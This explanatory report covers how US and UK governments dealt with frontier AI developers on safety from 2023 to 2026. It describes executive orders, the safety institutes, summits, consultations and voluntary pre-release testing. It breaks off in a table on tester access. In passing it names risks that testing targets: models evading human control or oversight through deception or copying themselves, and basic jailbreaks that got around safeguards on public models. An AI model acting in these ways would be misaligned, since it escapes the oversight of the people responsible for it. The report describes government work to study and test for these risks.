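# How the US and UK governments engage with frontier AI companies on safety

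## What had the two governments set up by the end of 2024?

Since 2023 the US and UK governments have dealt directly with the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. They have collected public promises from these companies, founded institutes to test their models and invited their chief executives to summits. For a time, the US also required the companies to report on what they were training. Nearly all of this depended on goodwill or executive decisions. Neither Congress nor Parliament had passed a law on the safety of these systems by the end of 2024, so a new president or minister could undo most of it. In January 2025 a new US president revoked the reporting requirement, the only part that was binding on the companies.

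Whether US and UK regulators are open to dialogue with industry, as people who follow the field often claim, depends a good deal on which public bodies count as regulators.

### Frontier models, and who deals with them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model when the events below began but is now far behind the most capable models. Companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers. The most important ones here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

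Governments singled these models out because they can do so many different things. A health regulator knows what failures to look for in a program that reads X-rays. But a model that writes software and answers chemistry questions may also help someone break into a hospital's network or make a nerve agent, and its developer often learns what it can do only after training it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly applicable model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;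 finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets; and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests or added other safeguards.

The word "regulator" causes more confusion than the word "frontier", because people use it for public bodies with very different powers:

- Legislatures, meaning Congress and Parliament, make law. Only they can give a public body new powers over private companies.
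- Ministries and departments, such as the US Commerce Department and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, write policy, spend money and negotiate with companies, within the powers that legislatures have already granted.
- Enforcement agencies, such as the US Federal Trade Commission or the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which polices data protection, can investigate a company and act against it when it breaks the law. These are regulators in the strict sense.
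- Testing institutes examine models and advise the rest of government. They have no power to set a rule or punish anyone.

The two bodies that frontier developers talk to most about safety are testing institutes: AISI in Britain, and the American body that began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became CAISI. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, says that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. It adds that AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers, though it seems to have more influence within its own government.

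A US president's executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, which must follow it. It can bind a private company only where Congress has already passed a statute giving the executive some power over that company. Biden's order needed such a statute, and his lawyers used one that was more than seventy years old.

### Britain: from the white paper to AISI

The British government began by deciding not to create an AI regulator. In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which left AI to existing regulators in fields such as data, competition, medicines and finance. It gave them five principles to apply: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and a way for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. The principles had no statutory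 force. Ministers expected to add a legal duty on regulators to take account of them, but no government had done so by the end of 2024.

The white paper was based on the view that AI does harm in particular uses, and that the regulator of each use understands it best. This approach works reasonably well for a hiring tool or a medical scanner, but badly for a frontier model, which has no single use and therefore no obvious regulator. No existing body was responsible for checking, before release, whether a new general-purpose model would help a novice make a pathogen.

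The UK government filled part of this gap by recruiting staff rather than legislating. In the spring of 2023 it announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair it, and later named it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce was meant to give the government its own technical staff to examine the models.

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models for safety. Chief executives of the leading companies and some civil society leaders joined that day's discussions.

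As the summit closed, Sunak turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, or AISI. The UK government's press release of 2 November 2023, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, called it the first such institute in the world. Hogarth stayed on as chair. The institute was to test new frontier models, including open-source ones, before and after release. It was also to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI altogether, which the government described as the most unlikely but extreme case. Its first task was to build processes for testing the models that developers expected to release the following year. Testing a large model takes a lot of computing power, and the institute received priority access to a new national supercomputing network.

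The press release also carried warm but vague statements of welcome from the heads or senior executives of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The executives said they looked forward to working with the institute. None of them promised in those statements to hand over a particular model by a particular date, and the government had no means of making them do so. The government wanted developers to stop "marking their own homework", but developers still decided whether the institute could examine their models.

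The release also claimed that the institute put the Taskforce on a "permanent footing". This was an administrative promise. AISI did not have statutory footing, which would mean that an act of Parliament set its existence and powers. A year later, Oliver Ilott, then AISI's director, and Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that the government still planned to provide it. They called the move critical to giving the institute the power and independence it needed. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had not published its bill by the end of that year.

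After a year, AISI had evaluated 16 models, according to Ilott and Leung. They named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with AISI to test their most advanced systems. They also wrote that AISI never endorses a model as safe, and that it cannot publish all its results because many contain sensitive material.

### America: promises, then an order

The Biden administration began with voluntary commitments from companies. On 21 July 2023 it announced eight, made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed up in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Executives from the original seven also welcomed AISI in November 2023.

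The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They promised to protect model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it. They also promised to give outsiders a way to report flaws, to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and to publish what their systems could and could not do. Finally, they promised to research the risks that AI poses to society and to build AI systems that help with society's largest problems. These public promises were voluntary, meaning that the companies faced no legal penalty for breaking them. They had no deadlines, and nobody was appointed to check compliance.

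Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley, went further. Most of its provisions told federal agencies what to do. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI law and policy, classes the order as applying primarily to government rather than to the private sector. That is fair for the document as a whole, but it can hide the part that mattered most to frontier developers. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to impose, within 90 days, a duty on companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model or had shown an intent to do so. They had to report on a continuing basis:

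- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, which means structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, together with whatever the company had done in response.

The red-teaming was to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Until NIST wrote that guidance, companies had to report any tests they ran of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, discover and exploit software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself.

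The order used computing power as a proxy for danger when setting which models the duty covered. Until Commerce set new criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because a much smaller model might help design a pathogen. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, along with their location and total computing power. This applied to clusters in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at that speed, a cluster would take 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform the 10²⁶ operations of the main model threshold. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum and would take longer.

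A company can count the computing power it uses to train a model, and can estimate it before training starts. But computing power is a crude measure, because it doesn't show what the resulting model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly a fifth of the threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models rather than at those on sale when Biden signed the order.

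The executive order could bind private companies because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. Critics, including Republicans in Congress, objected that lawmakers had never meant the Act for routine oversight of software. The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules, under a separate emergency-powers law, that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

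Section 4.2 imposed only a duty to report. A company whose tests went badly had to tell the government, but the section did not require it to wait for an answer and did not allow Commerce to stop a release.

The order gave NIST a good deal of technical work on testing, and the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, during the week of the Bletchley summit. The National, in *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), describes NIST, which dates from 1901, as the keeper of the country's official time and a source of US standards for data encryption, cellular networks and the internet. The choice of NIST, which does not enforce rules, suggests an approach based on measurement. Industry generally trusts the agency because measurement is its work. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that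 gave it access to their major models before and after release.

NIST built a consortium around the institute, for companies, universities and other groups that wanted to help decide how to measure AI safety. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium started in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to some 280, but that NIST had shared no public record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. Without such a record, the membership figures are weak evidence of dialogue.

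### The two countries together

The two institutes had declared a partnership at Bletchley, and on 1 April 2024 the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding setting out what it would involve. The institutes planned to align their methods, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model, and explore exchanging staff. A memorandum of this kind states an intention and creates no legal obligation, but this one did lead to joint work. By November 2024, Ilott and Leung had reported several joint testing exercises with the US government. Ten countries or blocs had similar institutes by then, which had formed an international network that was about to hold its first meeting.

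South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, which produced two separate texts. In one, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without appropriate mitigations, such as helping with chemical and biological weapons or evading human oversight. In the other, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 companies made their own promises. The signatories included American firms as well as Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, Zhipu in China and two companies from the United Arab Emirates.

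The Seoul commitments were more specific than the White House ones. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and the commitments named no outside body that could overrule it.

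| Initiative | Date | Binding? | On whom | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK white paper | March 2023 | No | Existing UK regulators, as guidance | Nobody; regulators kept the powers they already had |
| White House commitments | From July 2023 | No | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Nobody |
| Order 14110, reporting duty | October 2023 to January 2025 | Yes | Developers of models above the threshold; owners of very large clusters | Commerce Department, under the Defense Production Act |
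| Order 14110, most other provisions | October 2023 to January 2025 | Yes | Federal agencies | The president |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | No | 28 countries and the EU | Nobody |
| AISI | November 2023 | No | Companies that chose to take part | Nobody; AISI has no power to compel |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | No | Companies that chose to take part | Nobody; the institute had no power to compel |
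| US–UK memorandum | April 2024 | No | The two institutes | Nobody |
| Seoul statement by governments | May 2024 | No | 28 international partners | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | No | 16 companies at first | Nobody |

### The order goes, and the institutes change their names

Biden's order, the only measure in the table that bound frontier developers, lasted less than fifteen months. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

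Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled 78 actions of the previous administration. Biden's AI order is the fifty-ninth on the list. Some accounts wrongly attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, Trump's own order on AI, which he signed on 23 January. But its text in the Federal Register (2025) already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", and directs officials to review every policy and rule that agencies had adopted under it. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which reproduces the list, confirms this. It opens with a letter of 17 March 2025 in which Trump tells the Speaker of the House that Order 14148 revoked Order 14110. The opening section of Order 14148 criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation, but does not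 mention AI.

Order 14148 removed the basis for the reporting duty when it revoked the earlier order. It did not affect the US AI Safety Institute, which remained part of NIST, or the White House commitments, which were not legally binding.

Both governments then dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The British government renamed its own the AI Security Institute, which kept the same initials, on 14 February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber-attacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been on the institute's list of risks when Sunak launched it.

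In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's industry consortium became the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026 and asked existing members to sign an amendment accepting its wider scope, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.

The American body has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order published by the White House. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" on websites and in official documents, according to the text printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Within two weeks the press was calling the center CAISSI, and its full name is now the title of NIST's page, *Center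 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page describes the center as industry's primary point of contact within the US government for testing and gives it the task of making "voluntary agreements" with developers, but lists no power to require a test.

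## Are the regulators open to dialogue?

In 2024, officials in both countries repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI companies, and they generally did listen. They ran consultations, read the responses and sometimes revised their drafts. They were worse at explaining their decisions, and some of their closest contact with companies left little public record. Nearly all of the dialogue concerned advice that companies were free to ignore. Claims that regulators are "open to dialogue" often conflate a government's willingness to listen to companies with its willingness or ability to require anything of them.

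### What people said in 2024

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, said in an interview on 31 July 2024 that her institute needed to be "working hand in glove with the companies, with civil society, with academia" (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). She also said "we're not a regulatory organization", and gave the speed of the technology as one reason. She said the companies were eager to cooperate and that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with the institute on tests. The agreements signed a month later covered only OpenAI and Anthropic.

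Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that he was happy with that agreement and thought it important for such testing to happen at the national level. The agreement was with a body that had no power to compel OpenAI, and California's legislature was at the time passing a state safety bill that OpenAI opposed.

In Britain, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan promised to "work closely with AI developers, with academics and civil society members" in her February 2024 foreword to the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the response to the consultation on its white paper. She added that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the government's approach. Feryal Clark, a minister in the Labour government that replaced hers, focused more on requirements. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 30 July 2024, Clark (2024)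 repeated a promise to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. She also wrote of engaging the United States and other governments, but did not mention companies.

On his blog, Albert Sanchez-Graells (2024), a law professor at Bristol, found "very little movement from the original approach and proposals" in Donelan's response.

All of these people had a position to defend, so their statements don't settle much. Four narrower questions are easier to check:

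- Invitation: does the body ask for views, and can anyone answer?
- Publication: can an outsider read what the body received?
- Reply: does the body say what it made of the views, and why?
- Change: does the final decision differ from the proposal?

Whether feedback changed a policy is the hardest thing to establish. Officials may revise a text for their own reasons, and they may be right to reject a bad suggestion. But a regulator that never changes anything after asking for feedback is probably not listening to it.

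### Britain's white paper consultation

The British government took comments on its white paper for twelve weeks, from 29 March to 21 June 2023, and asked 33 questions. It received 409 written responses, or 359 after officials removed duplicates, blanks and spam. It also says it engaged 364 individuals in person, but that figure is the sum of 278 people at roundtables, 42 at outside events, 28 bilateral meetings and 16 regulators, so it seems to count meetings and organisations as people. The government still sought a wide range of views. Its 19 roundtables included one on marginalised communities, one for open-source developers and one for ordinary citizens.

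The department was less open about publishing the responses. It summarised the answers instead of printing them, and named only respondents who had used its online survey and accepted its privacy terms. Its list has 207 names and leaves out the 150 submissions that came by email. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind is on the list, although Donelan counts both as supporters. They may have responded by email or talked to ministers directly. Either way, readers can't check exactly what they supported or on what conditions.

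The government's replies were unusually thorough. For each group of questions, officials summarized what respondents thought and then said what the government would do. They also defined "some" as between a tenth and a fifth of respondents, and "a majority" as more than half.

The consultation also changed some decisions, though not always in the direction most respondents wanted. The white paper had suggested a central pool of AI experts for regulators to share, and a majority of respondents liked the idea. Regulators wanted help to build tools and skills in their own fields. The government sided with the regulators and chose to give them a £10 million fund instead. Respondents also strongly supported a sandbox, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, and most favoured versions involving several regulators. The government said these answers had helped it decide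 on a joint advice service instead. It turned down requests to add product accreditation or access to data.

The government did not change its position on the bigger question of legal force. Most respondents agreed that regulators should have a statutory duty to take account of the five AI principles. The government said that it would "not rush to legislate" and kept the duty under review. A majority also doubted that existing law would divide responsibility for AI fairly between those who build it and those who use it. The government replied that it was still analysing the problem, although elsewhere in the document it made a case for binding duties on frontier developers in future.

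Sanchez-Graells was therefore right about the policy's structure but a little harsh about its details. The government was much easier to persuade about how to help regulators than about whether to give them new duties.

The department also planned to make its next round of consultations, in 2024, "targeted", meaning that it would pick whom to ask. These would cover a register of AI risks and how to judge whether the framework was working. Targeted consultations bring better-informed answers and fewer surprises.

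### The regulators that can enforce something

Britain's existing regulators do have legal powers, and they talk to industry constantly. Little of that conversation is about frontier safety.

The UK Government asked a number of regulators to publish their strategic approach to AI by 30 April 2024. Those that did included the Information Commissioner's Office, the communications regulator Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority. These documents set out which of a regulator's existing rules apply to AI and what the regulator plans to do next. They are useful to a bank that wants to deploy a chatbot, for example. But the Government conceded in its response that many regulators "can struggle to enforce existing rules and laws" on developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. The Competition and Markets Authority did review foundation models in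 2023, focusing on competition and consumer protection.

The same four regulators opened their joint advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, as a one-year pilot in April 2024. A firm with a new product could send in a question that fell under more than one regulator and get a single informal answer. The regulators then published anonymised case studies so that other firms could use the advice. This kind of practical dialogue suits a start-up that doesn't know which regulators' rules apply to it. The hub explained existing rules, but it was not a place to argue for changing them.

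The ICO also audited companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools, with their agreement, to examine how the tools handled personal data. In November 2024, it reported that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others inferred a candidate's gender or ethnicity from their name. It made nearly 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part.

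That acceptance rate is high for a voluntary exercise, probably largely because of the ICO's other powers. The recruitment firms were dealing with a regulator that can order an audit when a company refuses one and can fine a company that breaks data protection law. No British body has comparable powers over frontier AI developers on safety.

### Two American requests for comment

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Open weights help researchers and small companies, but a developer that has released them cannot take them back. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises the president on communications policy, ran the consultation. It took comments from 26 February to 27 March 2024 under its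 notice *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

Anyone could comment, and NTIA put all 332 comments online. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that generally favours light regulation, urged NTIA not to restrict open models at all, arguing that restrictions would slow innovation without reducing the risk. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), published on 30 July, concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor showed that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act, with options including limits on access to models. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) welcomed the result the same day.

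NTIA does well at inviting comments, publishing them and replying to them. It is harder to tell whether the comments changed anything. NTIA said that it had based the report "in large part" on the feedback, but it had published no draft or opening position to compare with the report. NTIA was also frank that waiting for evidence has a weakness, because evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released the dangerous model.

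In early 2025 the Trump administration also invited comments, on its planned AI Action Plan, with a deadline of 15 March. It received far more responses, 10,068 according to NITRD (2025), the federal office that coordinates computing research. Several companies published their own submissions before the White House (2025) released the full collection in April.

The consultation on the White House's AI plan was the most open of the period by volume of published comments, with 10,068. But the administration issued the plan in July 2025 without a question-by-question response like those the British government publishes, so commenters had no official way to learn what became of their comments. IAPP, rather than the administration, compared the comments with the plan to see how well public opinion matched the White House's priorities.

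The wording of a question also matters. In April 2025 the administration asked for comments on a new research strategy. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), it asked how to rewrite the previous administration's plan to make the US the "unrivaled world leader in AI". People who thought the old plan had the right aims could still respond, but the question was worded as if those aims were wrong.

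### One document, before and after the comments

The best evidence that commenters changed a US government text comes from NIST AI 800-1, a set of guidelines advising developers on how to stop people from deliberately using their models to cause harm. The US AI Safety Institute published the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and gave the public 45 days to comment. It published a second draft under the same title in January 2025. Both drafts and several of the comments are public, so anyone can trace how the text changed.

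SIIA, the trade association for software and information companies, wanted the institute to spread responsibility beyond the developer, allow for differences between open and closed models, and admit how little anyone can yet measure. It also warned against advice that might expose companies to legal risk. The other detailed comment, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, came from Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford. They agreed with several of SIIA's points but also wanted the most capable developers to do more.

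| What commenters asked for | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for others in the supply chain (SIIA; Schuett and colleagues) | Other parties matter but "are not the focus" | A new section with steps for eight groups, from cloud providers to the public |
| Allowance for open models (SIIA; Schuett and colleagues) | An objective to manage the risk of model theft | An objective to protect the model from unauthorised access "(if necessary)" |
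| Physical as well as digital security (Schuett and colleagues) | Plan "security practices" | Plan "information security and physical security practices" |
| Frank language about scientific limits (SIIA) | A list of seven measurement problems | A similar list, and a note that science may not yet allow developers to meet some objectives fully |
| Less reliance on risk thresholds (Schuett and colleagues) | Decide what level of misuse risk is unacceptable | Match expected capabilities to safeguards and other mitigations |

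Most of these changes are sensible. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't need advice on preventing their theft, so the words "if necessary" make the guidelines usable for open models.

The change to risk thresholds is more debatable. In the July draft, the institute advised developers to begin by listing threat profiles, each of which combined a malicious actor, a harmful task and the model capability that would help with it. The developer would then estimate the damage from each, decide in advance what level of risk was unacceptable, and release the model only if the risk stayed below that level. Schuett and colleagues objected to basing the decision on whether estimated risk exceeded a threshold. Nobody can confidently estimate the probability that a given model will lead to, for example, a biological attack. They suggested that the guidelines also cover capability thresholds,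 which would require a developer to have certain protections in place if tests show that a model can do a particular dangerous thing.

The institute made part of the requested change. In the January draft's version of the practice, it tells developers to match capabilities to protections and mentions a company's risk tolerance only as something to consider. It no longer tells them to decide beforehand which risks they would refuse to accept. In March 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked the institute in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) to recommend that companies settle on unacceptable levels of risk before they measure any. The concern is that a company that sets its limit after seeing the results can choose one that its model passes.

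The institute also loosened its advice on red teams. In its July draft, it told developers to "rely on" outside experts who were meaningfully independent of the company. In the January draft, it listed independence as one of several factors to consider. It also changed "guidelines" to "voluntary guidelines" in the opening.

The institute did not explain these last changes in its public summary. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) credits feedback from more than 70 experts and lists five main updates, including the new material on open models and the supply chain. The list doesn't cover the missing risk limit or the weaker wording on red teams. It also doesn't mention AI systems that act on their own, which Schuett and colleagues had asked for advice on monitoring, or systems that act in groups, which the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments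 to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) had raised.

NIST also didn't say which comments led to which changes. It is reasonable to guess that a comment had influence if it made a distinctive request that appears in the next draft, such as the one about physical security. But when a trade association and a research group both asked for the same thing, no one outside NIST can tell how much each influenced the change. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, says that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations", which may well be true.

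The second draft of AI 800-1 came out on 15 January 2025 and cited Biden's executive order as part of its basis, but Trump revoked the order five days later. The comment period still ran until 15 March, the same day as the deadline for the AI Action Plan. Kelly had promised guidance that her staff would revise on "a really fast timetable", but an update to the news item *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes AI 800-1 as still an active project in August 2025, seven months after the second draft. The site belongs to a company that sells AI audits, so the update is weak evidence for what NIST intended.

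### By invitation only

Some of the contact took place in groups whose members were chosen by officials. People can speak more freely and in more technical detail there, but outsiders have to take the results on trust.

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium is the largest of them. Kelly told CSIS that its members came from the frontier developers, civil society, universities and industries such as healthcare and finance, and that it had just set up task forces on subjects including biosecurity and safeguards. She expected members to improve the institute's tests and guidance. They may have done so, and SIIA asked the institute to consult the consortium before finishing AI 800-1. But there is no public record of the consortium's meetings, so outsiders cannot trace a member's advice as they can a published comment.

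Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues from both parties held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. The first brought together Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives with union and civil-rights leaders. Schumer said afterwards that he had asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and that everyone in the room had raised a hand. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, both objected to holding the session in private. The organisers published written statements from many participants. In May 2024 they released a policy roadmap that recommended large sums for AI research and left committees to draft laws. Despite the agreement Schumer reported at the first forum, Congress passed no law on the safety of frontier models.

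The Department of Homeland Security announced an AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024, as Biden's executive order had instructed. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, alongside civil-rights leaders, academics and public officials. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, on who should do what to keep AI safe in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure.

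### What remains in 2026

The channels did very differently on the four tests, and most of them have since closed.

| Channel | Who could take part | What became public | Reply | Visible change | State by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK white paper consultation | Anyone | Summaries and some names | Question by question | Some details, not the main structure | Closed in 2024 |
| UK AI and Digital Hub | Firms with a suitable query | Anonymised case studies | To each firm | None intended; it explained existing rules | One-year pilot over |
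| ICO recruitment audits | Firms that agreed | Overall findings | Recommendations to each firm | By the firms | Audits finished; legal powers remain |
| NTIA on open weights | Anyone | All 332 comments | In the report | Unclear, as there was no draft | Closed in 2024 |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Anyone | Two drafts; some commenters posted their own comments | A short list of updates | Yes, in several passages | Still active in August 2025 |
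| AI Safety Institute Consortium | Members | No record of meetings | None in public | Unclear | Has a new name and is recruiting |
| Senate AI Insight Forums | The senators' guests | Many written statements | A roadmap | No law | Ended in 2023 |
| Homeland Security AI board | The secretary's appointees | A framework | The framework itself | Unclear | Ended in January 2025 |
| AI Action Plan | Anyone | 10,068 comments | None individually | Outsiders must compare | Closed in 2025 |

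The Homeland Security board ended in Trump's first week, when the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The consortium survived as the NIST AI Consortium. The institute also survived, and was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and then CAISSI, its present name, in autumn 2026. It is still industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Frontier developers can therefore still talk to the US government, but members of the public have to wait for the next request for comment, and nothing obliges the administration to issue one on frontier safety.

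In Britain, companies can still talk to AISI, which cannot enforce anything, and to the existing regulators, whose rules mostly miss frontier models.

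## What happens when a government institute tests a model before release?

These governments work most closely with frontier developers during pre-deployment testing, which is voluntary at every step. A developer gives AISI or CAISI temporary access to an unreleased model. The institute's staff test it for a few days or weeks and tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to change before launch. This testing has led developers to fix weaknesses, especially where the two sides worked together for months, but neither institute can use its findings to hold back a release.

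### The agreement

In Britain, testing began with the political understanding reached at Bletchley by 11 countries and the leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. By the spring of 2024, AISI had tested one frontier model before its release, though people were soon arguing about how much access the companies had promised.

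On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they provided for early access to major new models and joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work with AISI on suggesting safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding. The two companies published descriptions of the work in September 2025, which some later accounts mistakenly give as the date of the memoranda.

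CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The total seems to include tests of models already released, so it doesn't show how many models CAISI tested before release.

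The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret knowledge of weapons or hacking that they could not enter into a company's ordinary system. Staff from other parts of government may take part, and they give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies.

Microsoft announced an agreement with AISI on the same day. According to UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, it covers ways of evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, as well as research on how chatbots respond to people in sensitive situations. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* opens by reporting that Google and xAI would also hand their models to AISI, but NIST's announcement about those two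 companies concerns only CAISI. AISI had signed a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

None of these announcements specifies how many days the testers get, which versions of a model they receive or who can veto publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually give outsiders non-public access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments.

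### Choosing the model

UK AISI concentrates on models that it expects to match or beat the best existing ones. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) explains that the institute used training compute as a rough guide, much as Biden's executive order did. The institute accepted that this could miss a dangerous model trained with little compute.

Some of the 16 models it evaluated in its first year were already public. In April 2024, for example, it tested several publicly available language models and found that even basic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) worked on them.

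AISI wanted more than a single test before launch. If a developer connects a released model to web search or lets customers retrain it, the model's capabilities change and earlier test results may no longer hold. AISI proposed testing when a model in training first beats the previous best model, after major updates, and when outsiders discover new ways to get better performance from it.

The institutes can test only the unreleased models that developers offer them. In 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

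### What the testers can see

How much a test can prove depends heavily on what the developer lets the testers see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest guide to this. It treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, because a developer can provide plenty of one and little of another.

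| Kind of access | What testers can do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send prompts and read the answers | That a danger exists, if they find one; finding none proves little |
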